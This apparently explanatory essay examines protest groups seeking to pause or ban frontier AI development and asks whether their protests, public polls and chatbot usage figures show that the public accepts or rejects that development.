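# Protests to pause or stop AI as evidence about public acceptance

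## The groups, their demands and the idea of public acceptance

Since 2023, members of a handful of activist groups have marched, fasted, blocked doors and gone to jail to halt the development of frontier AI. The term covers both the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. Most of the protests target the companies doing that work, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The older groups mainly fear that AI systems smarter than people could escape human control and cause human extinction. The newer ones worry at least as much about jobs, surveillance and who gets to make decisions about AI.

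Activists and critics both read these protests as evidence about the wider public. Many activists believe that most people would choose to stop AI development if asked, while critics see the protesters as a fringe. Neither reading makes much sense without knowing what each group wants, since people who march for a treaty and people who sit in for a permanent ban hold different opinions.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

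The movement began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published a letter asking AI companies to pause further development. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts, including Musk, signed it (Morgan, 2026). The companies did not pause. Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht and staged its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the letter inspired the group's name, and the institute is now its largest single funder.

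PauseAI has since grown into a network of local groups in more than 14 countries. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare, founded and leads PauseAI US, a separate organization. Both organizations want an international treaty that halts frontier AI, but Elmore says in *Pause World* that the treaty could take many forms and that even a deal between the United States and China would be an improvement.

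PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty, to be signed by all UN member states, that would halt the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. The halt would last until people know how to build such systems safely and can keep them under democratic control. It would cover any system that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or seems likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. A new agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would have to approve large training runs. Narrow systems, such as software that helps diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt. Models already on sale are well beyond the proposed limit, but the proposal does not ask anyone to destroy them.

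A pause in this sense includes a condition for ending it, but PauseAI concedes that the condition may never be met. If nobody can work out how to align such systems with human aims, the proposal would never permit them. PauseAI's later campaign text, *AI not just coming for your job*, puts the burden of proof on the builders, who would have to satisfy independent evaluators before work could resume.

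PauseAI urges individual countries to act immediately but does not expect any of them to do so. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* explains that whoever builds the next system first stands to gain money or power, so no firm or country will give up its position alone. Maxime Fournes, the group's chief executive, has also openly said that the word "pause" is partly an organizing device. Fournes argues that a movement needs one clear demand, but that the real aim is to build a large group of people who understand the risks and would also support other measures, such as red lines or an international agency. Turnout at PauseAI protests may therefore overstate support for a pause, because some marchers may want much less.

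### Stop AI and the quarrel over breaking the law

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and fell out with it over tactics. Kirchner was organizing under the name "No AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most mental work), and held a joint protest with PauseAI US outside OpenAI on February 12, 2024. Reichstadter had a long record of civil disobedience for other causes, including a two-week hunger strike over climate change. Both wanted direct action, which is protest that interferes with its target directly, such as by blocking a door, even when it was illegal. PauseAI forbids illegal protest, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out."

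PauseAI US gave a milder account in November 2025, after the threat reported in WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. It said the leadership had refused to let the two men chain themselves to OpenAI's doors and obstruct people leaving, and that the men founded Stop AI for that reason. PauseAI US requires volunteers to sign an agreement to obey the law and renounce violence. Organizers turn away placards that show blood, and one volunteer keeps the sidewalk clear.

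Kirchner and Reichstadter launched Stop AI in 2024, with Derek Allen as a third co-founder according to a press release from Stop AI (2025). The quarrel was about methods, but the new group also had a different demand, a permanent ban. Stop AI argues in its proposal that an AI smarter than people might one day want something that leads to human extinction, and that no experiment could prove it never will. The group concludes that nobody should build such an AI, even to cure cancer. Its argument depends mostly on the step from "no proof" to "never". No technology comes with proof of permanent safety, so that step is justified only if the possible loss is so great that ordinary evidence of safety is not enough.

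Stop AI wants governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI, destroy every existing model at or above GPT-4's level, disband the companies devoted to building them, and ban AI-generated text and images. A new federal agency would oversee the ban, and its members would have to believe in advance that nobody can solve the problem of controlling such systems. Stop AI starts from the same limit as PauseAI, 10^25 operations, but would lower it to 10^12, which an ordinary laptop can perform in seconds. The group thinks this would leave room for some specialized tools, but very little modern machine learning would fit under the limit.

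Neither man belongs to Stop AI today. Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, Morgan reports. The group expelled Kirchner that November after an alleged assault on another member and remarks renouncing nonviolence. Its current leaders condemn violence and talk more about job loss, surveillance and autonomous weapons than their predecessors did.

### Stop the AI Race and the conditional pause

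Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher who fasted outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, organizes Stop the AI Race. Its main demand, set out for a march on March 21, 2026, is that the chief executive of each lab publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other lab does the same (Stop The AI Race, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI developers that progress may soon require a slowdown, but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. The condition answers this familiar excuse, because a company that pauses only when its rivals do won't fall behind them.

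*SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) quotes Trazzi as saying, "Once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause, I think we can enforce" it. But agreement alone would not guarantee a pause. If every lab promises to stop only once all the others stop, they could all keep their promises without any of them stopping. Somebody would still have to set a date and check that the labs comply.

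Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, describes the demand of the July 2026 march as a commitment to pause if every other major lab in the world "credibly" does so. Trazzi's version, in *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, also named China. Sloan, a writer who joined the march, saw the spirit of the demand in a post by the Anthropic Institute, which said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Trazzi objects that statements of this kind express an expectation and don't commit the company to pausing.

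The word "conditional" has another use in the same debate. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a treaty under which countries would pause once AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, judge the risks unacceptable. In both uses the condition determines when a halt begins, whereas PauseAI's conditions determine when it ends. A permanent ban has no conditions.

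By September 2026, Trazzi was also calling on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause inside the city.

### Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable

Pull the Plug is one of two newer groups with roots outside the AI safety world. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain in late 2025. The AI newsletter Transformer reported in *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* that the group wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a question and settle it together, to decide how AI develops. On the sign-up page for its *March Against The Machines*, the group asks the British government to fund these assemblies. This is a demand for a procedure, and an assembly could vote to let AI development continue.

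Pull the Plug marched with PauseAI in London on February 28, 2026, although their aims differed. According to PauseAI's press release (2026), PauseAI UK wanted a global pause on frontier research, while Pull the Plug wanted to halt the harms of existing products and bring those products under democratic oversight.

Irreplaceable is an American group that launched in August 2026. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded it, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). It is modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign, which filled Central Park in 1982. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United, the Women's March and Stop the AI Race. A "freeze" is a pause with mainly political conditions. A notice at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*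 (2026), describes a halt until there is a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. A plan is easier to produce than the proof of safety PauseAI asks for, so Irreplaceable's demand might be met while PauseAI is still protesting.

Several of these activists reject the label "anti-AI". When Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in November 2025, PauseAI supporters wrote in to complain about the term, and one insisted that the group opposes only AGI. The newsletter then clarified that not all of the groups oppose every form of AI. This matters for judging public acceptance because a person can like today's AI tools and still object to the race to build stronger ones.

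### Social license, legal permission and approval

The protesters say AI developers lack what is known in disputes over mines and pipelines as a social license, the informal acceptance of an activity by the people it affects, who can withdraw it. *The social license to operate* (2019) traces the mining industry's use of the phrase to a World Bank meeting in March 1997, where Jim Cooney, an executive at the mining company Placer Dome, argued that companies needed such a license in addition to a legal one. *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’* (2026) presents evidence that the expression is older than both Cooney's use of it and Henson Moore's in late 1996, the two usually cited as its origin. Mining companies did make it common, and in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, Cooney (2017) remarked that opponents of mines had since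 adopted it as an inviolable principle.

Legal permission is separate from public acceptance. In CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada*, Cooney distinguishes a government permit from the support of local communities and their allies. A company with only the permit may get stuck in court. Transformer noted in early 2026 that Britain and the United States lacked even the most basic AI regulation, so frontier AI developers there were relying mostly on the absence of a prohibition. The legality of their work is therefore weak evidence that anyone agreed to it.

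Acceptance also differs from approval, since people put up with many things they dislike. Yates and Horvath (2013), writing about resource projects, describe a social license as ranging from mere absence of opposition to vocal support, with different groups at different levels, which makes it hard to know when a company has one. Public acceptance of frontier AI, meaning the public's willingness to let the work go on, belongs near the bottom of that range. People can tell a pollster that AI worries them without refusing to let it continue, or use a chatbot every day without agreeing that its successors should be built.

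Consent is a stricter standard than acceptance. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Corporate Social License and Community Consent* observes that corporations that like to talk about social license are rarely willing to equate it with consent, which a community would have to give before operations began. Companies fear that requiring consent would give a few individuals a veto. The fuller text of the same essay, from the Carnegie Council, calls that fear unfounded. AI protests raise the same worry, because a few hundred people may seem to claim a veto on behalf of everyone.

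The comparison with mining is imperfect because a mining company can meet and bargain with the people who live near its mine. Frontier AI affects nearly everybody, and no community has ever met with the developers to give them its approval.

### Objection, contested legitimacy and withdrawn acceptance

Protests can support three claims about public acceptance, which require very different evidence. The weakest claim, objection, is that some people oppose building frontier AI strongly enough to act, and one sincere protester would make it true. A fast or a jail term helps to establish sincerity, because people who did not mean it would be unlikely to endure either. It is harder to be sure what a given protester opposes. Some signs at OpenAI's office in October 2026 read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and a person holding one may have no opinion about superintelligence.

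The middle claim, contested legitimacy, is that people publicly dispute the developers' right to proceed and that their reasons call for an answer. The claim does not require a majority. But the dispute must be about the right to build such systems, rather than the location of one building or the faults of one product, and the reasons must be good enough that an opponent would feel obliged to reply. A company's response, or lack of one, does not show whether the reasons meet this standard, because a firm can ignore a sound argument or answer a weak one for the sake of its image. The claim would fail if the reasons did not hold up under scrutiny, or if the developers had already given a reply that fair-minded critics could accept.

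The strongest claim is that acceptance has been withdrawn, meaning that the public once accepted frontier AI and no longer does. Showing this takes evidence from at least two dates, gathered from people who resemble the public as a whole. Marches are poorly suited to this because they display intensity, or how strongly people hold a view, whereas a claim about the public depends on prevalence, or how many people hold it. Stop AI cites 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute, in which 72 percent of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63 percent wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. It concludes that a majority already wants AI development to stop. However, wanting development to slow down is different from wanting it to stop, and polls from one year cannot show that people have changed their minds.

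Some activists make a related claim, which does not depend on history, that acceptance is missing because nobody ever asked for it. A Pull the Plug spokesperson said in London that "we didn't get any say in it". If that is right, there was no acceptance to withdraw. A defender of the companies could answer that years without opposition amount to acceptance in the thinnest sense Yates and Horvath allow. This has some force for the years before 2023, but hardly anyone outside the field knew then what the labs were attempting, and it is doubtful that people can accept something they have not heard of.

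The public can also stop accepting something without protesting, so small protests do not disprove the claim that the public has stopped accepting AI. But they do not support that claim either, so it must rest on surveys.

### Main events, March 2023 to November 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause.
- May 23, 2023: PauseAI protests at Microsoft's office in Brussels.
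- September 29, 2023: Elmore and other activists protest at Meta, as Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported.
- February 12, 2024: PauseAI US and Kirchner protest together outside OpenAI.
- 2024: Kirchner and Reichstadter start Stop AI.
- February 2025: police arrest three Stop AI protesters for blocking OpenAI's doors.
- September 2025: Reichstadter begins a fast outside Anthropic, and Trazzi follows outside Google DeepMind.
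- November 2025: an investigator for Stop AI's public defender serves OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena on stage.
- November 21, 2025: OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by Kirchner.
- December 2025: Reichstadter enters San Francisco County Jail, accused of defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI.
- January 2026: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind tells an audience at Davos that he is open to a conditional pause, by Stop the AI Race's account.
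- February 28, 2026: PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug march in London.
- March 21, 2026: Stop the AI Race marches to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.
- April 10, 2026: an attacker tries to firebomb Altman's home.
- July 11, 2026: Stop the AI Race and its allies march from OpenAI to Anthropic.
- July 29, 2026: more than 1,200 AI workers ask Washington to help plan a slowdown, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
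- August 2026: Irreplaceable launches.
- September 3, 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI.
- September 2026: PauseAI volunteers hold an emergency protest after the researcher Jacob Coxon quits Anthropic with a warning about extinction, as told in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*.
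- September 8, 2026: Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, part of the alarm behind Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).
- September 12, 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower improvement of AI models.
- October 20, 2026: Irreplaceable holds its walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses.
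- November 14, 2026: the date Pause IA, the French group, set for a march in Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese one, announced in Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*.

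## The view that acceptance is missing or has been withdrawn

On the first day of his fast outside Anthropic, Guido Reichstadter gave the lobby's security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to meet him about the dangers of AI. Reichstadter told The San Francisco Standard (2025) that he would go without food until Amodei agreed. According to Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, he wanted Amodei either to stop the work or to tell him in person why it was continuing. "None of these companies have a right to do what they're doing," Reichstadter said, because they were "consciously endangering" his life and everyone else's.

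Other protesters make much the same complaint. In a speech to almost 100 people at the Capitol in April 2026, Felix De Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, asked what right the AI companies had "to gamble with our lives" (*A future worth fighting for*). Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher who helps to lead Stop AI, told Democracy Now! from jail that tech executives know they are putting all of humanity at risk and carry on because they don't care (*AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*). Irreplaceable accuses them of "betting that we stay quiet".

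Put together, these complaints form an argument:

1. The people who build frontier AI say that it could kill everyone.
2. Nobody may impose such a risk without the consent of the people exposed to it.
3. The developers never asked for that consent.
4. Open resistance makes the public's refusal visible.
5. Therefore the developers lack public acceptance.

### The developers' own warnings

Leaders of AI companies have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. In 2023 Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and many others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, quotes Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's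 safety team for four years, says in a statement on the campaign group ControlAI's website that the companies' leaders understand superintelligence could kill every human on Earth.

The percentages are less reliable. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the fullest version of the consent argument, says Amodei gives a 25 percent chance that AI kills everyone. The host of PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson* says he gives the same odds that AI "dooms humanity", which might include outcomes short of extinction. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent is for AI turning out "catastrophic". PauseAI's *FAQ* compares humanity to passengers boarding a plane whose engineers see a 14 percent chance of a crash. That figure is the mean of AI researchers' estimates. The median is only 5 percent, though few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing either.

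Skeptics often object that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. PauseAI replies that researchers such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had no AI products to sell when they began warning about extinction. When senators asked Altman in May 2023 about an old blog post on the subject, he talked about jobs instead. PauseAI adds that firms normally play down the dangers of what they make. This is a good reply, but it is hard to reconcile with a remark by Connor Leahy, ControlAI's American director, who told Democracy Now! that the companies' published risk ratings are "all marketing". An activist can believe the companies' alarming statements and dismiss their reassuring ones only by assuming that admissions against one's own interest deserve more trust. That assumption is reasonable, but an alarming forecast may not always hurt a company that is raising money.

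A more serious difficulty is that believing in a risk does not make it real. A man who thought his kettle had a one in four chance of killing the neighbors would be reckless to switch it on, but his belief alone would not entitle them to a say in whether people use kettles. Similarly, the developers' statements may prove recklessness, but to show that the public needs to be consulted, the protesters also need evidence from people outside the companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming somebody builds AI that can outperform people at every task.

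That assumption matters because PauseAI says that today's models are not an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably won't be either. It argues that people have often underestimated the pace of progress, so it is safer to act as if little time remains. If nobody can say in advance which model will be dangerous, the only useful time to ask for consent is before anyone builds it.

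### Risk without consent

Taken literally, the demand for consent is too strong. If every exposed person had to agree, a single refusal among eight billion people could stop almost any technology. Everybody imposes some risk on strangers. Drivers do not ask pedestrians for permission, and airlines do not consult the people who live under their flight paths.

The protesters' best reply is that the public has agreed to driving collectively, through licenses, speed limits and other laws that voters can change. The journalist Sigal Samuel argues for treating AI similarly. In *Objection 1*, Samuel (2024) writes that few inventions could wipe out humanity, and that governments have sought treaties for those that might, such as nuclear and biological weapons. Samuel cites an old Roman proverb, "What touches all should be decided by all." Holly Elmore already calls for a collective decision of this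 kind. The Future of Life Institute's profile of her, *Holly Elmore*, describes a pause that would last until "representative oversight" is in place and development is safe.

On this reading, consent means approval by a body that answers to the people at risk. This makes the premise much more plausible but also riskier for the protesters, because a legislature might approve. Anyone who would still object after a fair vote is arguing about safety rather than consent. Stop AI's argument is already of this kind, since its permanent ban would leave the public no way to agree to the risk. The group could reply that no majority may risk the lives of a minority, or of children too young to vote. That is a serious point, but it would make the demand for consent impossible for any developer to meet.

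If advanced AI would cure diseases, a pause would also harm people without their agreement, because some patients would die before the cures arrived. Protesters can answer that governments can lift a pause but cannot reverse an extinction. That is true for humanity as a whole, but it does not help the patients who die in the meantime. Since both building advanced AI and pausing it endanger people without their agreement, this objection to a pause seems a better reason to consult the public than to let the companies decide.

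Developers also say that if they did not impose the risk, others would. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him, and Amodei wants democracies to have powerful AI so that they can resist autocracies. De Simone answers that it doesn't matter who first builds a machine that nobody can control. That holds only if control is impossible. If control depends on how careful the builder is, it matters a great deal who builds it first. But even a good reason for racing is not evidence that the public agreed to it.

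### Whether anyone asked

"Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," said Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute. This premise has the most support of all. In a 2016 interview quoted by Truthdig, Altman said that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board, because in their place he would wonder why OpenAI's founders got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never set up such a board, and its directors are mostly current and former executives.

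A defender of the companies could say that elected governments had the power to stop this work and chose not to, and that democracies handle most inventions this way. Nobody held a referendum on the telegraph, for example. Samuel replies that the telegraph did not threaten to end the species, and that it was hard to consult the public before mass communication existed. Samuel does not expect voters to settle technical details, and quotes Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, who would have them choose the direction of policy and leave the specifics to policymakers.

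Government inaction is also weak evidence of a decision if legislators don't know there is anything to decide. Leahy says that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about these dangers. This argument is getting weaker, because Congress has had a bill to ban superintelligence since September 2026, and a vote to reject the bill would be some evidence of a decision.

Aguirre then said that his institute had asked humanity in a poll, and that people found the race to superintelligence unacceptable. The poll may be good evidence of what people think. But a campaign group's poll cannot replace the missing consultation, because by the same reasoning a company's poll could count as humanity's acceptance.

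### From visible refusal to missing acceptance

Kaufmyn told Morgan that she wants people from every walk of life to demand that billionaires stop building dangerous technology "when we are telling them not to". It is unclear who "we" are. A blockade shows the refusal of the people sitting in the doorway, but not what passers-by think. Reichstadter ended his fast with a statement on behalf of "We who have everything at stake", which would include everybody. But he also told Morgan that his activism was "not necessarily about reaching everybody" and that he was looking for a viable coalition.

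PauseAI's fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, counts against the idea that the public has already refused to accept AI. It describes policymakers as facing "no political constituency that cares about existential risk", and mentions a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group but could not act without public support. A protester can fairly respond that people may object to AI long before they organize against it, though only surveys could confirm this.

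Even if every premise were true, the conclusion also would not follow. The premises about risk and consent show at most that the developers lack authorization, and people can accept what they never authorized. For example, most residents of a city had no say in where its airport was built, and most of them tolerate it.

The protesters' best reply borrows Samuel's standard for consent, which excludes agreement "born of ignorance or coercion". If the same standard applies to acceptance, people who have never heard of the danger have not accepted it. This is persuasive about those people, but it does not cover people who heard the warnings and were not concerned. Finding out how many such people there are requires evidence about public opinion, because arguments about rights cannot settle it.

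### Never given, or given and withdrawn

Activists often fail to distinguish the claim that the public never accepted frontier AI from the claim that it has stopped accepting it. Truthdig complains that companies are building superintelligence without "the permission or consent of the people", and also cites a fall in approval of AI. If the complaint is true, there was no acceptance to withdraw, but the fall in approval suggests that something like it used to exist.

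The political theorist David Beetham offers a way to keep the two claims apart. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), he argues that power is legitimate to the extent that it meets three conditions, each of which can fail separately. He is mainly concerned with states, but he applies the same account to employers and to marriage.

| Condition for legitimate power | Beetham's term for its failure | What the failure would look like in frontier AI |
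|---|---|---|
| Power follows established rules | Illegitimacy | Developers break the law |
| Beliefs shared by the powerful and those under them justify the rules | Legitimacy deficit | The law lets companies take risks that the public sees no justification for |
| Those under the power show consent by their actions | Delegitimation | People publicly refuse or withdraw their consent |

The complaint that nobody asked best fits a legitimacy deficit. The shared beliefs Beetham has in mind concern where authority comes from, why particular people are fit to hold it and how it serves the general interest. Altman's question in 2016 was about where his own authority came from. A company could answer that most people believe in free enterprise, which lets a firm build whatever the law allows. But Beetham points out that changed circumstances can make an old justification implausible even when nobody's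 beliefs have changed. People may believe in free enterprise as firmly as ever and still think it gives no one the right to risk human extinction.

A deficit can therefore exist without any protest or earlier acceptance, whereas delegitimation requires people to act. In his table, Beetham defines delegitimation as the withdrawal of consent, but elsewhere he also mentions refusal, so people who never agreed can take part. He adds that the damage grows with the number who join in. He also thinks that opposing a particular policy in a liberal democracy is ordinary politics and doesn't reduce the government's legitimacy. People who march to ask Congress for a treaty are engaged in ordinary politics, since they treat Congress as entitled to decide. Blocking OpenAI's doors comes closer to delegitimation because the protesters aim to make the company's work impossible.

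Truthdig's best evidence of earlier acceptance is a survey by the jobs site Glassdoor, in which the share of American employees with a favorable opinion of AI fell from 81 percent in 2019 to 43 percent in 2026. The respondents were all employees, and their opinions were about AI in general. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, few of them can have been thinking about systems that might escape human control. The figures suggest that workers have soured on AI, but they do not show that workers ever agreed to the building of superintelligence.

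A proper baseline would be a survey from before 2023 that described the attempt to build AI more capable than people and asked whether it should continue. Truthdig cites no such survey. Unless one is found that shows broad acceptance, the claim that the public withdrew its acceptance is unproven, and the protesters would do better to say that the public never gave it.

Some people who once accepted AI development no longer do. According to PauseAI, most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, and many of them work in AI development and found the danger hard to admit. But these members knew far more about AI than most of the public, so their change of mind is weak evidence about whether other people have changed theirs.

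### What protest adds

The argument from consent does not depend on whether people protest. If developers are endangering everyone and need an authorization that nobody gave them, they are in the wrong even if nobody protests. Beetham calls it "quite inadequate" to assume that people consent to power whenever they are not openly protesting against it, because coercion can also keep them obedient. Similarly, a surgeon cannot treat a sleeping patient's silence as permission. The argument would also fail if the warnings about extinction turned out to be baseless, even if a million people had marched.

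Protest makes objections public. Beetham argues that withdrawing consent weakens the powerful only if other people know about it, which is why governments try hard to keep news of disobedience from spreading. Protest also makes it harder to presume consent. Once Reichstadter had left his letter in the lobby and sat down outside, nobody at Anthropic could claim not to know that anyone objected. Some activists have also tried to put the danger before a jury by pleading that they broke the law out of necessity. And if PauseAI is right about the politician who wanted to act but could not, a visible movement may give legislators a reason to consider a question they have so far avoided.

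Relying on protest is also risky, because if organizers present a march as the public's verdict, their opponents can treat a low turnout as a verdict in the companies' favor.

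## The view that the protesters are a fringe

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, thinks the public's behavior contradicts the protesters. He says in StationLM's transcript of *The a16z Show* that American voters tell pollsters AI is terrible and will kill all the jobs, but "if you watch the revealed preferences, they're all using AI." Other skeptics point out that hardly anyone turns up to the protests, or argue that those who do have absorbed the beliefs of a small and well-funded community. If they are right, a march against AI is very weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

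### More than a billion users

ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to figures that *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats from MIT Technology Review, and Google's Gemini had 950 million in July. Half of American adults use a chatbot, and a quarter use one every day. Economists tend to trust this kind of evidence more than surveys, because people can complain to a pollster without giving anything up. Someone who says AI frightens her but asks ChatGPT to plan her week has arguably shown that its usefulness matters more to her than her fear.

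*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which people who used AI more often generally trusted it more and felt better about it. The United States was one of only three countries where negative feelings outweighed positive ones. Gallup could not tell whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or whether people who are already comfortable with it are more likely to use it. If the second explanation is right, users' good opinion of AI is weak evidence of what everybody else thinks.

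The main weakness of the argument is that people can show a preference only through the choices they have. A ChatGPT user can choose whether to use the product, but that choice does not decide whether OpenAI trains a stronger system. Similarly, a commuter who drives to work may still vote against a new highway. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 49 percent of American adults used chatbots. Since only 16 percent expected AI to benefit society, many of those users must not have expected it to.

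A skeptic can answer that most of the AI models people now use would not exist if governments had adopted PauseAI's limit in 2024, so their popularity shows that people value what the AI race has produced. This is true, but people can value the results of a risk that AI companies took on their behalf without agreeing to further risks.

The fact that a billion people use AI is strong evidence that the public would not accept Stop AI's plan to destroy existing models, but much weaker evidence that it would reject PauseAI's proposal, which would leave those models in place.

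Andreessen's argument also depends on people being able to refuse AI if they wanted to. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,055 British adults, most of whom thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) puts the figure at 70 percent. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gives the examples of a Google search, which returns an AI answer at the top of the page, and a call to a company's helpline, which may reach an AI agent.

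This reply works against figures that measure exposure to AI, but less well against ChatGPT's billion users, who have to open the app themselves. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by the software company WalkMe in which more than half of workers had bypassed their employer's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the job by hand. People who can avoid a tool their employer has paid for can presumably avoid a chatbot. But refusing AI is not the same as joining the protesters. In the British survey, 42 percent deliberately limited their use, most often for privacy and security reasons.

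Much AI use is also casual. Weinberg (2026), in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, argues that most people who have tried AI use it only occasionally. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, cites PNC Bank card data in which about 2 percent of American households paid for an AI subscription, compared with roughly 25 percent for streaming. If complaints to pollsters are weak evidence because they require little commitment, then much use of free chatbots is weak evidence of acceptance for the same reason.

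### People who stay at home

The protests draw very few people compared with the populations they are meant to represent. A skeptic may say that far more people would show up if the public objected to frontier AI. This follows only if people who object to something usually protest against it.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who want a shared benefit usually don't work for it. If a pause made the world safer, it would also benefit people who had done nothing to bring it about. One person's effort hardly changes the outcome in a large group, but that person bears the whole burden of making it. A self-interested person will therefore leave the work to others even if she badly wants the result, which is known as the free-rider problem.

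Even when their lives are at stake, people have little selfish reason to join a protest. Suppose that one more marcher raises the chance of a pause by one in a billion, and that a pause would lower her own risk of dying by ten percentage points. If she values her life at $10 million, marching is worth a tenth of a cent to her. If she cares as much about each of eight billion other people as about herself, it is worth about $8 million. The numbers are invented, but the first people to march against a global risk will probably be unusually altruistic or unusually confident of their own influence. One would therefore expect the first crowds to be small and peculiar even if most people agreed with them.

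Olson thought that large groups overcome the free-rider problem mainly through coercion or benefits that only participants receive, as when a union offers its members insurance, and that small groups overcome it more easily. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, counts more than 800 community groups organizing against data centers in 49 American states, and describes a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that ended one project. Residents of a town know who will bear the noise and the water bills, and they have a real chance of winning. Their protests show that many people will act against something connected with AI, but also that they do so when they can expect to benefit.

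However, Olson's free-rider problem does not fully explain the low turnout at AI protests. The nuclear freeze campaign faced the same problem over a similar danger, yet it filled Central Park with demonstrators. It could draw on decades of fear of nuclear war, whereas the AI groups are only a few years old, but their newness becomes a weaker explanation every year.

Timur Kuran, another economist, offers a different explanation in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People hide their real opinions when they expect to be punished for voicing them, so a regime that nearly everyone hates can look secure until shortly before it falls. In an earlier article on the revolutions of 1989, Kuran imagined a society of ten people, each of whom will join the opposition once a certain share of the society has done so. One will act alone, two need 20 percent, and the others need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80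 and 100 percent. Only the first speaks out, so opposition stays at 10 percent. But if one of the two who needed 20 percent comes to need only 10, that person joins, which brings in the next, and so on until nine of the ten are in opposition.

Kuran's account applies to AI only in some settings. Americans who dislike AI risk little by saying so, and many of them tell pollsters they dislike it. The account fits better inside AI companies, where speaking out may end someone's career, and perhaps in offices where managers insist on AI. Activists could also easily misuse it, because they could explain any silence as hidden agreement. Anyone who relies on it should first have evidence that people are hiding their opinions, such as a gap between what they say anonymously and what they say in front of colleagues.

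Some people may also avoid the subject because they find it unbearable. Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with the British group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that AI safety and the climate movement both deal with "things which are too terrifying to contemplate" (*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). People who avoid thinking about extinction for this reason have neither accepted the risk nor objected to it.

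Turnout equals the number of objectors multiplied by the share of them who turn out. A march of 500 could represent 5,000 objectors if one in ten marches, or five million if one in 10,000 does, and nobody knows the right share for AI. Silence is evidence of acceptance when that share ought to be high, which requires that people know what is going on, can object easily and safely, and think that objecting might make a difference. For example, if a city held a referendum on a pause and hardly anyone voted for it, that would be strong evidence that people accepted AI development.

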